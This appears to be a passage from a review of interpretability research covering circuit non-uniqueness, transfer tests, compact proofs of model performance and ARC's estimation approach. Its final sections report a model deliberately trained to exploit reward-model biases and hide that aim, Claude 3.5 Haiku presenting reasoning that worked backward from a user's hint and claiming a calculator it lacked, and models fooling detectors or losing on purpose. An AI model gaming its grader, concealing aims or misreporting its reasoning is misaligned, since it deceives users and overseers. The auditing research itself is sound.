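Circuits for rare words were bigger in the four larger models, and in every model two circuits for the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than two for different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 38.5% within a band and 36.6% between bands. Although these differences suggest specialization, most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with word frequency, since even repeated extractions for the same band gave very different circuits.

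To see whether the differences affected what the circuits did, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions. They then added the edges that appeared in only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose on each band:

transfer efficiency = average rise on the other bands / rise on the edges' own band

A transfer efficiency of 1 means that the added edges raise accuracy equally on every band, and a value near 0 means that they raise it only on their own. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the edges' own band and by 73.3 on the others, which gives a transfer efficiency of 0.97. The lowest value for any model was 0.81. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only one to three points.

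The edges common to all five conditions were often not enough to reproduce the full circuit's performance, and in the largest model they recovered only 14% of its accuracy. But the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The smallest model did the task too poorly for a reliable estimate. Counting only the edges that appear in every circuit would therefore have missed a shared mechanism.

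A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect one. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or answering from a memorized table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six of the networks, removing attention heads damaged only the copying, and removing MLPs damaged only the memorized answers, so the researchers knew the two rules used different parts of the network.

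They then ran the same analysis on these six networks. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, and circuits for different rules by 21%. The transfer efficiency between rules was −0.06, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The analysis can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least in tiny networks where they are clearly separate.

The circuits were interchangeable, but they may still differ slightly. The band-specific edges helped their own band by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the missing signals with zeros, but most of the larger models barely worked under that condition. The models also settled on their answer in later layers when the words were rare, so the processing was not identical.

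A second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, gave similar results, with transfer efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99.

### How a loose test hides the problem

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit by keeping only its edges. Many studies use a looser test that keeps every outgoing edge of any part with at least one edge in the circuit. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all conditions reached about 12% accuracy under the strict test and about 97% under the loose one.

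The loose test can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect because it includes many edges the circuit leaves out. It can also make two circuits seem to agree when most of the result comes from those extra edges.

### Two circuits with almost no edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, kept the model and the task the same. They searched GPT-2 small for a circuit that solves the indirect-object task when everything else is set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges.

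The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, out of roughly 32,500 in the model, and both were 100% accurate. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in at least one of them. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The overlap in nodes was much higher, at 64.2%, so the circuits differed mainly in how they connected many of the same nodes.

The search penalized overlap, so the low figure doesn't show how much circuits usually overlap. Without the penalty, circuits from two searches with different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. The search method also affects which circuit is found. ACDC checks the heads within a layer in an arbitrary order, and changing this order produced circuits that averaged 353 edges but had only 174 in common.

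Accuracy here means giving the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. A circuit could do this on every prompt and still give very different probabilities from the full model. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the lowest overlap between circuits rose from 6.4% to 34% when they required the circuits to match the model's full output distribution. Some of the difference between circuits therefore comes from requiring them to reproduce so little of the model's behavior.

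Chen and colleagues argue that both circuits are active in the normal model and support the task independently, but one of their own results makes this doubtful. When they removed the first circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the few edges the circuits share are essential, or other parts of the model interfere with the second circuit when the first is missing. Each circuit works in isolation, but neither seems to work as a backup for the other.

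Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits found with the penalty. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. However, those 11 edges were over 90% accurate by themselves, and three of them were 86.7% accurate by themselves. The three form a chain from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. When the researchers excluded these three edges from the search, they found no circuit for the full task with more than 80% accuracy.

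Chen and colleagues did find good circuits without the three edges when they treated the two name orders as separate tasks. This may be because each task is much easier. If the indirect object always comes first, a circuit can get every answer right by giving the first name, without checking which name is repeated. They don't say what these circuits compute, but a narrow set of prompts can allow explanations like this one that would fail on a broader set.

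### Why many circuits can fit the same behavior

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence is enough to distinguish it from the alternatives. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues, who checked every candidate circuit in toy networks and found many that made no errors. Each of these circuits had several possible interpretations.

Chen and colleagues argue mathematically that we should expect this in larger models too. The basic idea is that different sets of numbers can have the same sum. For example, 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, although the two sets have no number in common. The more numbers there are to choose from, the more often this happens.

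In the argument, each part e of the model adds a fixed list of amounts, s(e), to the outputs on the test prompts. The list has D entries, one for each relevant output on each prompt. The effect of a circuit C is then the sum

S(C) = Σ s(e), over all parts e in C

Suppose a circuit uses k of the model's E parts, and no part adds more than B to any output in either direction. Every entry of S(C) must then be between −kB and kB. Divide this range into intervals of width δ. The number of possible combinations of intervals across all D entries is at most

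K = (⌈2kB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

If there are more than K circuits with k parts, at least two must fall into the same combination, so their effects differ by at most δ on every output. If there are many more than K, some pair in the same combination must also share few parts.

Finally, if the circuit is accurate enough, it must give the same answer as the model. Each of its logits has to differ from the model's by less than half the margin by which the model prefers its answer. For a margin of 2, each difference has to be less than 1.

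This depends on the model having a clear preference on every prompt and on the effects of its parts adding up almost linearly. Linear approximations work best for small changes, but these circuits omit about 96% of the model's edges. The counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other. Their agreement with the full model is a further assumption, and it is most of what the argument would need to prove.

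The counting condition is also hard to meet. GPT-2 small has 156 parts (144 heads and 12 MLPs), and there are about 6 × 10⁴⁵ ways to choose half of them. If each output has ten intervals, then K = 10ᴰ, so the argument guarantees a matching pair for at most 45 outputs, such as one output on each of 45 prompts. Counting individual edges would give a higher but still finite limit.

The argument therefore makes non-uniqueness plausible but does not establish it for realistic tests. The experiments are better evidence. The argument also suggests that an explanation has fewer alternatives when it has to work on more prompts.

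### How the results fit together

The four studies varied different things and compared circuits in different ways, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though one finds the same circuit on different prompts and another finds different circuits on the same prompts.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Repetitions of a name | All heads and original edges | 10 or 20 extra edges |
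| Franco and colleagues | Name order and wording | Many of the heads | Signals that direct the heads |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | Performance across conditions | Many of the edges |
| Chen and colleagues | Only the search | Accuracy and most nodes | Nearly all edges |

Circuits look more similar when researchers compare heads than when they compare edges or signals. Franco and colleagues found that their clusters became clearer as they moved from comparing components to comparing edges and then signals. GPT-2 could therefore use the same heads for every version of the indirect-object task, as Nainani and colleagues found, but use them differently depending on the order of the names.

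A real difference in mechanism is more plausible when prompts differ in name order than when they differ in word frequency. Reversing the names changes which cues are available, because being second in a pair identifies the right name in only one of the two orders. Models can solve the copying task the same way whether the words are common or rare. The clusters by wording in Pythia-160M are more doubtful evidence of different mechanisms, since most of the changes in wording don't affect how the task can be solved. Testing each circuit on the other prompts would help to settle both cases.

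### What carries over to attribution graphs

Some of these problems are smaller for attribution graphs. To build a graph, researchers calculate the direct effects among all active features and then prune them, rather than searching for a small circuit that can do the task. The same prompt and transcoder should therefore give the same graph each time.

Each edge also combines every route between two features. In one example from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), these routes ran through more than forty attention heads in an ordinary model. Circuits that send the same information through different heads could therefore have the same feature graph.

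However, the choice of transcoder also introduces differences between graphs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, points out that the interpreter learns the nodes of a feature graph, so the graph depends on how they were learned. It recommends treating such graphs as hypotheses. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders have led to different accounts of how Gemma 2 2B continues a software license. Even with the same transcoder, feature splitting can result in different features for the same step on two prompts.

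Similar graphs can also be misleading. Franco and colleagues found a difference in what causes a head to attend to one name rather than another, but the standard attribution graph holds attention fixed. So two prompts could give nearly the same graph even if the model chose the name in different ways.

Bayat Makou and colleagues did not study features and leave open whether feature circuits have the same problem. There are good reasons to expect the problem there too, but the size of the effect is unknown.

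### Testing function instead of comparing structure

If several circuits fit the same behavior, a mechanism's absence from one is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The first circuit Chen and colleagues found lacks 1,193 of the edges in the second. Removing parts one at a time is not a reliable check either. In their tests, removing any one of the three core edges from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

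A claim about how a model does a task can hold even when researchers disagree about which components belong to the circuit. In the copying task, some attention heads record which word came before each word, and others use these records to find an earlier match and copy what came next. In the largest Pythia model, all 25 heads with this copying pattern of attention were in the part shared by the circuits from every condition. The claim that the model copies by matching earlier text therefore doesn't depend on which extracted circuit is right.

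Transfer tests are a direct way to support such claims. Researchers take a circuit found on one set of prompts, run it on another set, and compare it with the circuit found there. The studies suggest several precautions:

- Keep only the edges that belong to the circuit, since extra edges can hide its failures.
- Compare the circuit with the whole model and not just with the right answer. The standard circuit in GPT-2 scored well on altered prompts because the test had removed information that the model used.
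- Extract each circuit several times and keep the edges that appear in most of the results. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions.
- Include a case in which the mechanisms are known to differ.

For attribution graphs, a similar test would take a group of features from one prompt and check whether changing those features has the predicted effect on other prompts. Birardi and Paulo's swaps between state capitals are a step toward such a test. Repeating the test with several transcoders would show which results depend on the choice of transcoder.

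An interchange intervention tests whether an internal state plays the same role on two prompts. Suppose the right answer is "Mary" on one prompt and "Alice" on another with a different format. Researchers copy the model's state at a chosen layer and position from the run on the second prompt into the run on the first. If the model now answers "Alice", later layers can use the state in the same way in both formats. The swaps of rhyme information between couplets were interchange interventions.

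Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped states at the last position between prompts whose words differed in frequency. In the four larger models, swapping at the most effective layer changed the output to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This rate differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points between pairs of prompts from the same frequency band and pairs from different bands.

This is good evidence that the final answer has the same form in every band. But the swap worked best in the models' late layers, where the state may already contain the finished answer. The swap could then work even if the model had reached the two answers in different ways. Testing the earlier steps requires swapping an intermediate result, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California.

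In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to check whether two models use the same algorithm without describing it. They create variants of each model by changing parts outside its known circuit, then measure how closely a linear transformation can match the internal representations of one model to those of another. If a model resembles its own variants no more than it resembles the other model, they treat the two models as equivalent.

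The score ranges from 0 to 1. On the indirect-object task, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This is consistent with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The method assumes that changing parts outside the circuit leaves the algorithm intact. That may not hold if a model has several valid circuits for a task, because a part outside one circuit may belong to another.

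All these tests cover only the prompts researchers choose. For example, if the indirect object always comes first, a model that outputs the first name behaves the same as one that outputs the name that appears only once. A circuit for either rule would pass every transfer test between such prompts, and the difference would appear only when someone reversed the order of the names.

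## From an explanation to a proof or an estimate over all inputs

Researchers have tried two ways of extending an explanation of a model to inputs the model is never run on. One is to prove a result for an entire set of inputs. The other is to estimate the result without a guarantee, which researchers hope will work on larger models.

### What a compact proof consists of

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned explanations of a small model into proofs about its accuracy. Their theorems have the form

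E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

where t is an input drawn from a stated distribution, l is its right answer, M(t) is the model's output and f is a score. The theorem guarantees that the average score is at least b. In their experiments every input is equally likely, and f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so b is a lower bound on accuracy.

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program calculates a number from a model's weights, and the argument shows that this number can't exceed the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular model completes the proof for that model, and the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations in that run.

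A program that always returns 0 meets this requirement, but its bound is uninformative because it holds for any model. A program that runs the model on every input returns the exact accuracy but takes far too long for most models. With a good explanation, researchers can write a program that skips most of this computation and still returns a high bound. A mistaken explanation can make the bound lower but never false, so the bound measures the quality of the explanation without relying on human judgment.

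### Three proofs about the same model

The model reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to check every one, as with the addition problems. The model is a transformer with one attention layer, one head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the copies' average accuracy was 99.92%.

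The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so 50 gets about 12 times as much as 48. The order of the numbers has little effect, as does the value of the last number, where the model gives its answer.

The brute-force proof uses none of this and runs every input.

The cubic proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. Take the input 12, 50, 7, 23. The head adds up what it copies from each position, so a mixture of 12 and 7 can't interfere with the correct answer more than the worse of the two repeated. Leaving aside the small effect of order, if the model outputs 50 for both 12, 50, 12, 23 and 7, 50, 7, 23, it must also output 50 for the original input. The proof accounts for order by assuming the worst possible order.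 The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, regardless of the input's length.

To avoid checking every combination of three numbers, the sub-cubic proof takes each pair of largest and last number and assumes the worst case for any third number that is sufficiently small. This works only because small numbers get little attention. It also makes the result less accurate, because the proof has to allow for a number that both draws the most attention and does the most harm when the head copies it, even if no such number exists.

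| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed (average of 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The sub-cubic figure depends on a trick for adding two quantities that share a variable. Suppose f is 0 when y is 1 and 10 when y is 2, while g is within 1 of 10 when y is 1 and within 1 of 0 when y is 2. The sum f + g is never below 9, but adding the separate minimums of f and g, 0 and −1, guarantees only −1. Moving the average of g for each y into f makes f equal to 10 in both cases and leaves a remainder of at least −1, which raises the guarantee to 9. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guaranteed an accuracy of only 34.9%.

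Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs used more of the explanation, and their bounds were usually lower. Among proofs of about the same length, bounds tended to be higher for models that fit the explanation more closely.

### How small errors make a bound empty

Researchers studying a circuit can replace the parts outside their explanation with average values, but a proof must assume worst-case values, because those might occur on some of the inputs it covers. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

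When an explanation leaves out many parts, their worst-case combined effect can be much larger than their typical effect. Suppose it leaves out 100 parts, each of which shifts a score by 0.1 in one direction or the other, and the right answer leads by 5. If all the parts shift the score against the right answer, the total is 10 and the proof fails. If their directions are random and independent, the shifts mostly cancel, and a typical total is 0.1 × √100 = 1. A total of at least 5 against the right answer would then occur on about three inputs in ten million. A proof can ignore the worst case only if it includes a reason why the parts never all shift the score the same way.

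Gross and colleagues met this problem in a one-layer model. The head's attention scores depend on a product of several matrices, and a very simple approximation of the whole product is accurate. When they approximated the matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound was vacuous. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

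The unexplained parts of an attribution graph include the error nodes, whose values researchers know only for the prompt they traced. A proof about other prompts would have to assume the worst errors that could occur on them. The average errors measured for Claude 3.5 Haiku don't limit the worst case, and there is no known useful bound that covers every input.

### From toy networks to language models

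Later proofs extended the method to MLP layers in networks trained on narrow mathematical tasks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied transformers that add numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier work had explained the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how the MLP turned one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. The error of such an approximation can be bounded using the positions and widths of the rectangles, so the researchers could bound the MLP's error across all 3,481 pairs of numbers without running the network on each one.

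Proofs can also help to decide between explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier studies had explained such networks differently, and neither explanation was enough to prove a useful bound on accuracy. Using a new explanation, which included structure that both had missed, the researchers proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate, in a third of the time that brute force took. The bound was lower for the other 55%, so the explanation may be incomplete for many of them.

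Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand for one kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe based on a crosscoder, a relative of the transcoder that reconstructs the activity of many layers from one set of features. It limits the error layer by layer:

error bound after layer ℓ = K(ℓ) × error bound after layer ℓ−1 + new error at layer ℓ

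Here K(ℓ) is the most that layer ℓ can magnify a difference in its input. If every K were 2 and each layer added 0.1, the bound would be 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, 1.5 after four and more than 100 after ten. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the recipe gives a useful bound within a single MLP layer, but its bound for the full model is too loose to be informative. Cross-layer transcoders would probably face the same problem, since their errors also pass through many layers.

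Some researchers prove claims about a circuit instead of a whole model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver, a program that can confirm a claim for every input in a declared set or return a counterexample. One claim is that a small circuit always makes the same decision as a short written program. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof-based work still uses small models because the techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers.

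### Proofs about nearby inputs

Proofs can reach larger models if they cover only small changes to a given input. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded the errors of transcoders and sparse autoencoders around particular sentences, which is a first step toward solving the problem of error nodes. For each layer, they defined a region of internal states by replacing words in a sentence with synonyms, then proved that no state in the region gives a reconstruction error above some limit δ in any coordinate.

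The limits were large. At layer 1 of GPT-2, the sparse autoencoder's δ was below 1, but synonym swaps could change the model's activity by a similar amount. Later layers had larger limits, and direct searches found larger errors there too, so the increase didn't come only from a cautious proof method. Retraining a sparse autoencoder with the proof in mind cut its limit by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 most active features would stay in the top 20 throughout the region. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of single-synonym swaps.

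These proofs cover one layer at a time. To cover the whole model, the researchers would have to show that every input in one layer's region produces an output inside the next layer's region, and their regions are still too small for that. They also built each region from sampled sentences, so a rewording they didn't sample could fall outside it.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly asked whether an attention head keeps attending most to the same token when every number in the input vectors changes by up to ε. The original study of indirect objects gave two heads in GPT-2 small the same label because both detect a repeated name. With ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could certify one head on all 60 test sentences but the other on only one. Looking at attention on the unchanged inputs would not have revealed this difference in robustness.

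The method also ran on a model with 355 million parameters, but results beyond the first layer rely on an error term estimated from samples, which weakens the guarantee. The regions are also tiny. By the researchers' calibration, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest single-token swap. The region around a sentence therefore contains no other sentence, so a certificate for it doesn't directly apply to any other prompt.

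### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest that replacing worst-case guarantees with typical-case ones might avoid the buildup of errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, now works mainly on this approach.

ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* sets out a goal for developers who have a detector C for catastrophic outputs and a distribution D of inputs. They could train the model to minimize the probability of a catastrophe while adjusting D to maximize it. To do so they need to know that probability, but after n tests without a catastrophe, sampling can't distinguish between rates far below 3/n.

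In ARC's example, the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling each condition separately takes about three million runs, while observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

Such an estimate relies on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The estimate also applies only to D, so it would miss a trigger such as the year 2032 unless D includes inputs that contain it.

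ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read these explanations. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, and an algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate. An attribution graph, by contrast, is left incomplete so that a person can read it.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC chose random sampling as the standard for judging whether an estimate is good enough. Running a network M on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, that takes 10,000 runs. If the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the variance is 0.25 and the typical error is √(0.0001 × 0.25) = 0.005.

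The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an analysis of the network can always do at least as well. In its simplest form, every architecture has an estimator G, and every set of weights θ has an explanation π that is at most about as long as θ, such that

(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M(x)]

and G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.

G must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it computes its answer from the network's structure, without treating the inputs it has tried as typical. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and G finds an output of 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, adjusting the average for those 100 inputs only, because there is no structural reason to expect the same output elsewhere. ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic",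 so the principle isn't yet a precise mathematical statement.

The simple form also allows π to just state the answer. ARC prevents this by giving the network a second input, c, and requiring G to be accurate on average over random values of c, because a short explanation can't list the answer for every c.

Another version requires that someone can find the explanation. An algorithm would track the network during training and build π at the same time, using at most about as much compute as the training itself.

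Matching sampling would not be enough to measure very rare catastrophes. ARC also conjectures that a method able to match sampling on every network, including those with little structure to exploit, would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

### A result for wide random networks

In May 2026, ARC published a proof for one class of networks, MLPs with random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates a particular network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs.

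For example, suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. A neuron that sets negative values to zero has an average output of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 on each. If the next layer computes twice the first output minus the second, its average output is 2 × 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.40.

To continue through another layer of neurons, the algorithm needs more than the average, because the new values no longer follow a normal distribution. It therefore tracks quantities called cumulants, updating them layer by layer up to a chosen order. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order ones describe how values vary together, and higher ones describe departures from a normal distribution. Including higher orders generally gives more accurate estimates in wide networks but takes more computation.

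The theorem concerns networks with fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, as their width n grows. If the error tolerance ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², the algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in about n/ε² operations, while sampling needs about n²/ε². The result holds on average over the random weights, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy for every network.

The experiments used the more common neurons that set negative values to zero, and networks up to 256 neurons wide. At that width, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling at the highest order tested. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. Some minor steps took up most of the running time, but Wu and colleagues expect better software to fix this.

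### Estimating rare events

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on estimating low probabilities. They changed the last layer of neurons so that each returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, which turns the average output into the probability of a rare event. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take.

Sampling on that budget is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% at probabilities 100 times below that threshold, or about two in a million. It beat every other method tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below the threshold.

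For trained language models, the closest evidence is Wu and Hilton's study of small transformers, which compared two ways to estimate how often a model produces a particular rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the token more likely, then corrects the estimate for oversampling them. Activation extrapolation fits a simple distribution to the model's scores and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling is less promising for hidden triggers, because it has to find inputs that come close to producing the rare behavior.

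### The distance to trained language models

Wide random networks are probably the easiest case for this approach, because their weights are independent by construction and their neurons are therefore only weakly related. Training adjusts the weights together to produce particular behavior, which creates coordination that an assumption of independence leaves out. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the network moved away from random weights.

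They propose treating trained weights as a mixture of learned structure and randomness, but have not worked out how. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights, where only the second layer was trained. Language models also have attention layers and learn from real text, which has no formula that an algorithm could start from.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, says ARC's work rests on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behavior is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. In the discussion below the post, he writes that "we can't yet succeed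 even for the simplest networks". He says that explaining the networks in AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained models, would be a huge milestone. One of these models has only 432 parameters.

Christiano's case for the first bet is that mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising results eventually. This history is weaker support for the second bet, because it doesn't show how much more work an explanation takes when the phenomenon comes from trillions of parameters.

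Another objection is that ARC chose its form of explanation too early. Its methods depend on deciding which parts of a computation to treat as independent, and nobody has shown that this is a good way to describe what a trained language model has learned. ARC's best answer is that its approach can now be tested by checking whether an estimator matches sampling on a given class of networks. Christiano thinks that if the approach is wrong, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

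### Specifying aligned behavior

A proof needs a score f, and an estimate needs a detector C. Both were easy to write down in the examples above, because everyone agrees on which of four numbers is the largest and whether a value is above 3, but nobody has a formula for whether a language model's output is aligned.

ARC would start by building the detector C from a group of AI systems that investigate each output. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than C could learn to fool it. In that case, even a correct proof that C never returns 1 would not show that the model is safe. Similarly, if C always missed one kind of deception, even an estimated alarm rate of 10⁻¹⁸ would put no limit on how often that deception occurred.

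A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argues that the difficulty is more basic, because alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and the situation. Judging whether an employee did what a manager wanted requires knowing the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, who else was affected and whether the employee could have asked. The same action can be right in one situation and wrong in another, so on this view even a complete explanation of the model's computation would not determine which parts of it matter for alignment.

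Christiano did not reply to this comment, but his replies to others partly answer it. An estimator never has to represent what a model is trying to do. If a chess program sometimes loses on purpose, a good estimator will give it a lower chance of winning those games, because the program's reasons for playing well are absent. Likewise, developers could ask how likely it is that an incident would look terrible if people investigated it thoroughly. They would need to define what investigators would conclude, which is easier than defining alignment.

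Christiano concedes that this would not catch a takeover so well hidden that no investigation would reveal it. To cover that case, developers would have to define failure by what is actually happening rather than by what people would observe. He thinks explanations could help by identifying the causes behind the patterns in people's observations. ARC has done little on this recently because he expects that finding explanations at all will be the main bottleneck.

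Developers can specify some narrower requirements today, such as that a model never outputs a certain password. Proving that a model meets such a requirement would be useful, but a model could meet a long list of them and still deceive its users in a way nobody had thought to list.

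## What these explanations can show about a model's alignment

Developers can look inside a model for particular kinds of misbehavior, even though nobody has a formula for aligned behavior. Lindsey and colleagues tried this on a model that Samuel Marks and other Anthropic researchers had trained to have a hidden aim.

### A model trained to please its grader

During training, a reward model scores a language model's answers, and the language model learns to give answers that score well. Reward models have flaws, so a language model could learn to exploit those flaws instead of learning to be helpful.

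To create a model with this aim, Marks and colleagues gave it invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models' biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on only some of the biases, but it began to act on the others too, for example by ending a poem with an extra verse about the poem. This suggests it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models. The researchers also penalized it for mentioning the biases, so it kept its aim secret when asked.

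Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model and found a feature for the biases in the invented study. In ordinary text, it was active almost only where the study or its biases were mentioned. But it was also active on all 100 short prompts formatted as dialogue between a human and an assistant. Without the dialogue format, only one of the same prompts activated it, a request for a poem about Paris. Five related features were active on 19% to 100% of the dialogues and at most 3% of the plain prompts.

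If the 100 prompts were a fair sample, the 3/n rule implies that the main feature is off in at most about 3% of such dialogues. Most single graphs can't support a claim like this about a distribution. But the claim is only about when the feature is active. If a feature is active in nearly every dialogue, we can't use its activity to tell which replies the hidden aim affects.

To find out, the researchers built graphs for three biased replies and suppressed the bias features in each case.

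| Biased reply | Before | With bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a verse about the poem | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advises calling 911, after a list of law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Advises voting, after the same list | 56% | 0% |
| Names chocolate as the best soup ingredient | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

In the poem graph, features for dialogue and for AI activated the bias features, which combined with poetry features to activate features for adding something to a finished text.

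In the chocolate graph, by contrast, the path through the bias features was weak, and most of the support for "chocolate" came from features for herbs and other ingredients, which promoted the word directly. Marks and colleagues had trained the model on this bias, and the training seems to have produced a separate habit alongside the general aim. Removing a hidden aim might therefore leave some of the related behavior in place.

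This is good evidence that circuit tracing can connect a known aim to particular replies, but much weaker evidence that it would find an unknown one. The researchers knew what to look for, and the invented documents made the feature easy to recognize. There would be no such documents for an aim that arose by accident.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest inspecting the features and circuits tied to assistant dialogues. Most of these would presumably be harmless, but an auditor would need less advance knowledge for this search and would not have to guess the model's aim before starting.

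### When written reasoning hides the real steps

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to check whether this reasoning matched the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In one problem, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and gotten 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated this value. The graph showed that it had worked backward from the user's answer, since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8.

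The researchers then changed the user's suggested answer, and the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. The model still reached the right answer when they varied the hint on a problem it could solve, the square root of 0.64. A graph of one prompt had led to a prediction about other prompts, and anyone could check that prediction without looking inside the model.

Without a hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and the model seemed to be guessing, though Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method could have missed one. They also began with a clear idea of what they would find, so the study does not show how the method would perform in an open-ended audit.

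### Testing whether explanations predict behavior

The hint experiment suggests a general way to test explanations, by checking whether they help predict what a model will do when the prompt changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) applied this test on a large scale in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using an automated system called CHIVE.

CHIVE runs a model on many prompts, most of them from real conversations, and looks for unexpected behavior. An AI agent then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short function called "randomNum" in 26 of 30 replies. The misleading parameter names "max" and "min" were apparently the cause, since the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

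The researchers turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions. A second agent saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and had to estimate the probability that the edit would change how often the behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. Some agents could also use one of three tools to read the model's internal activity:

- An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity.
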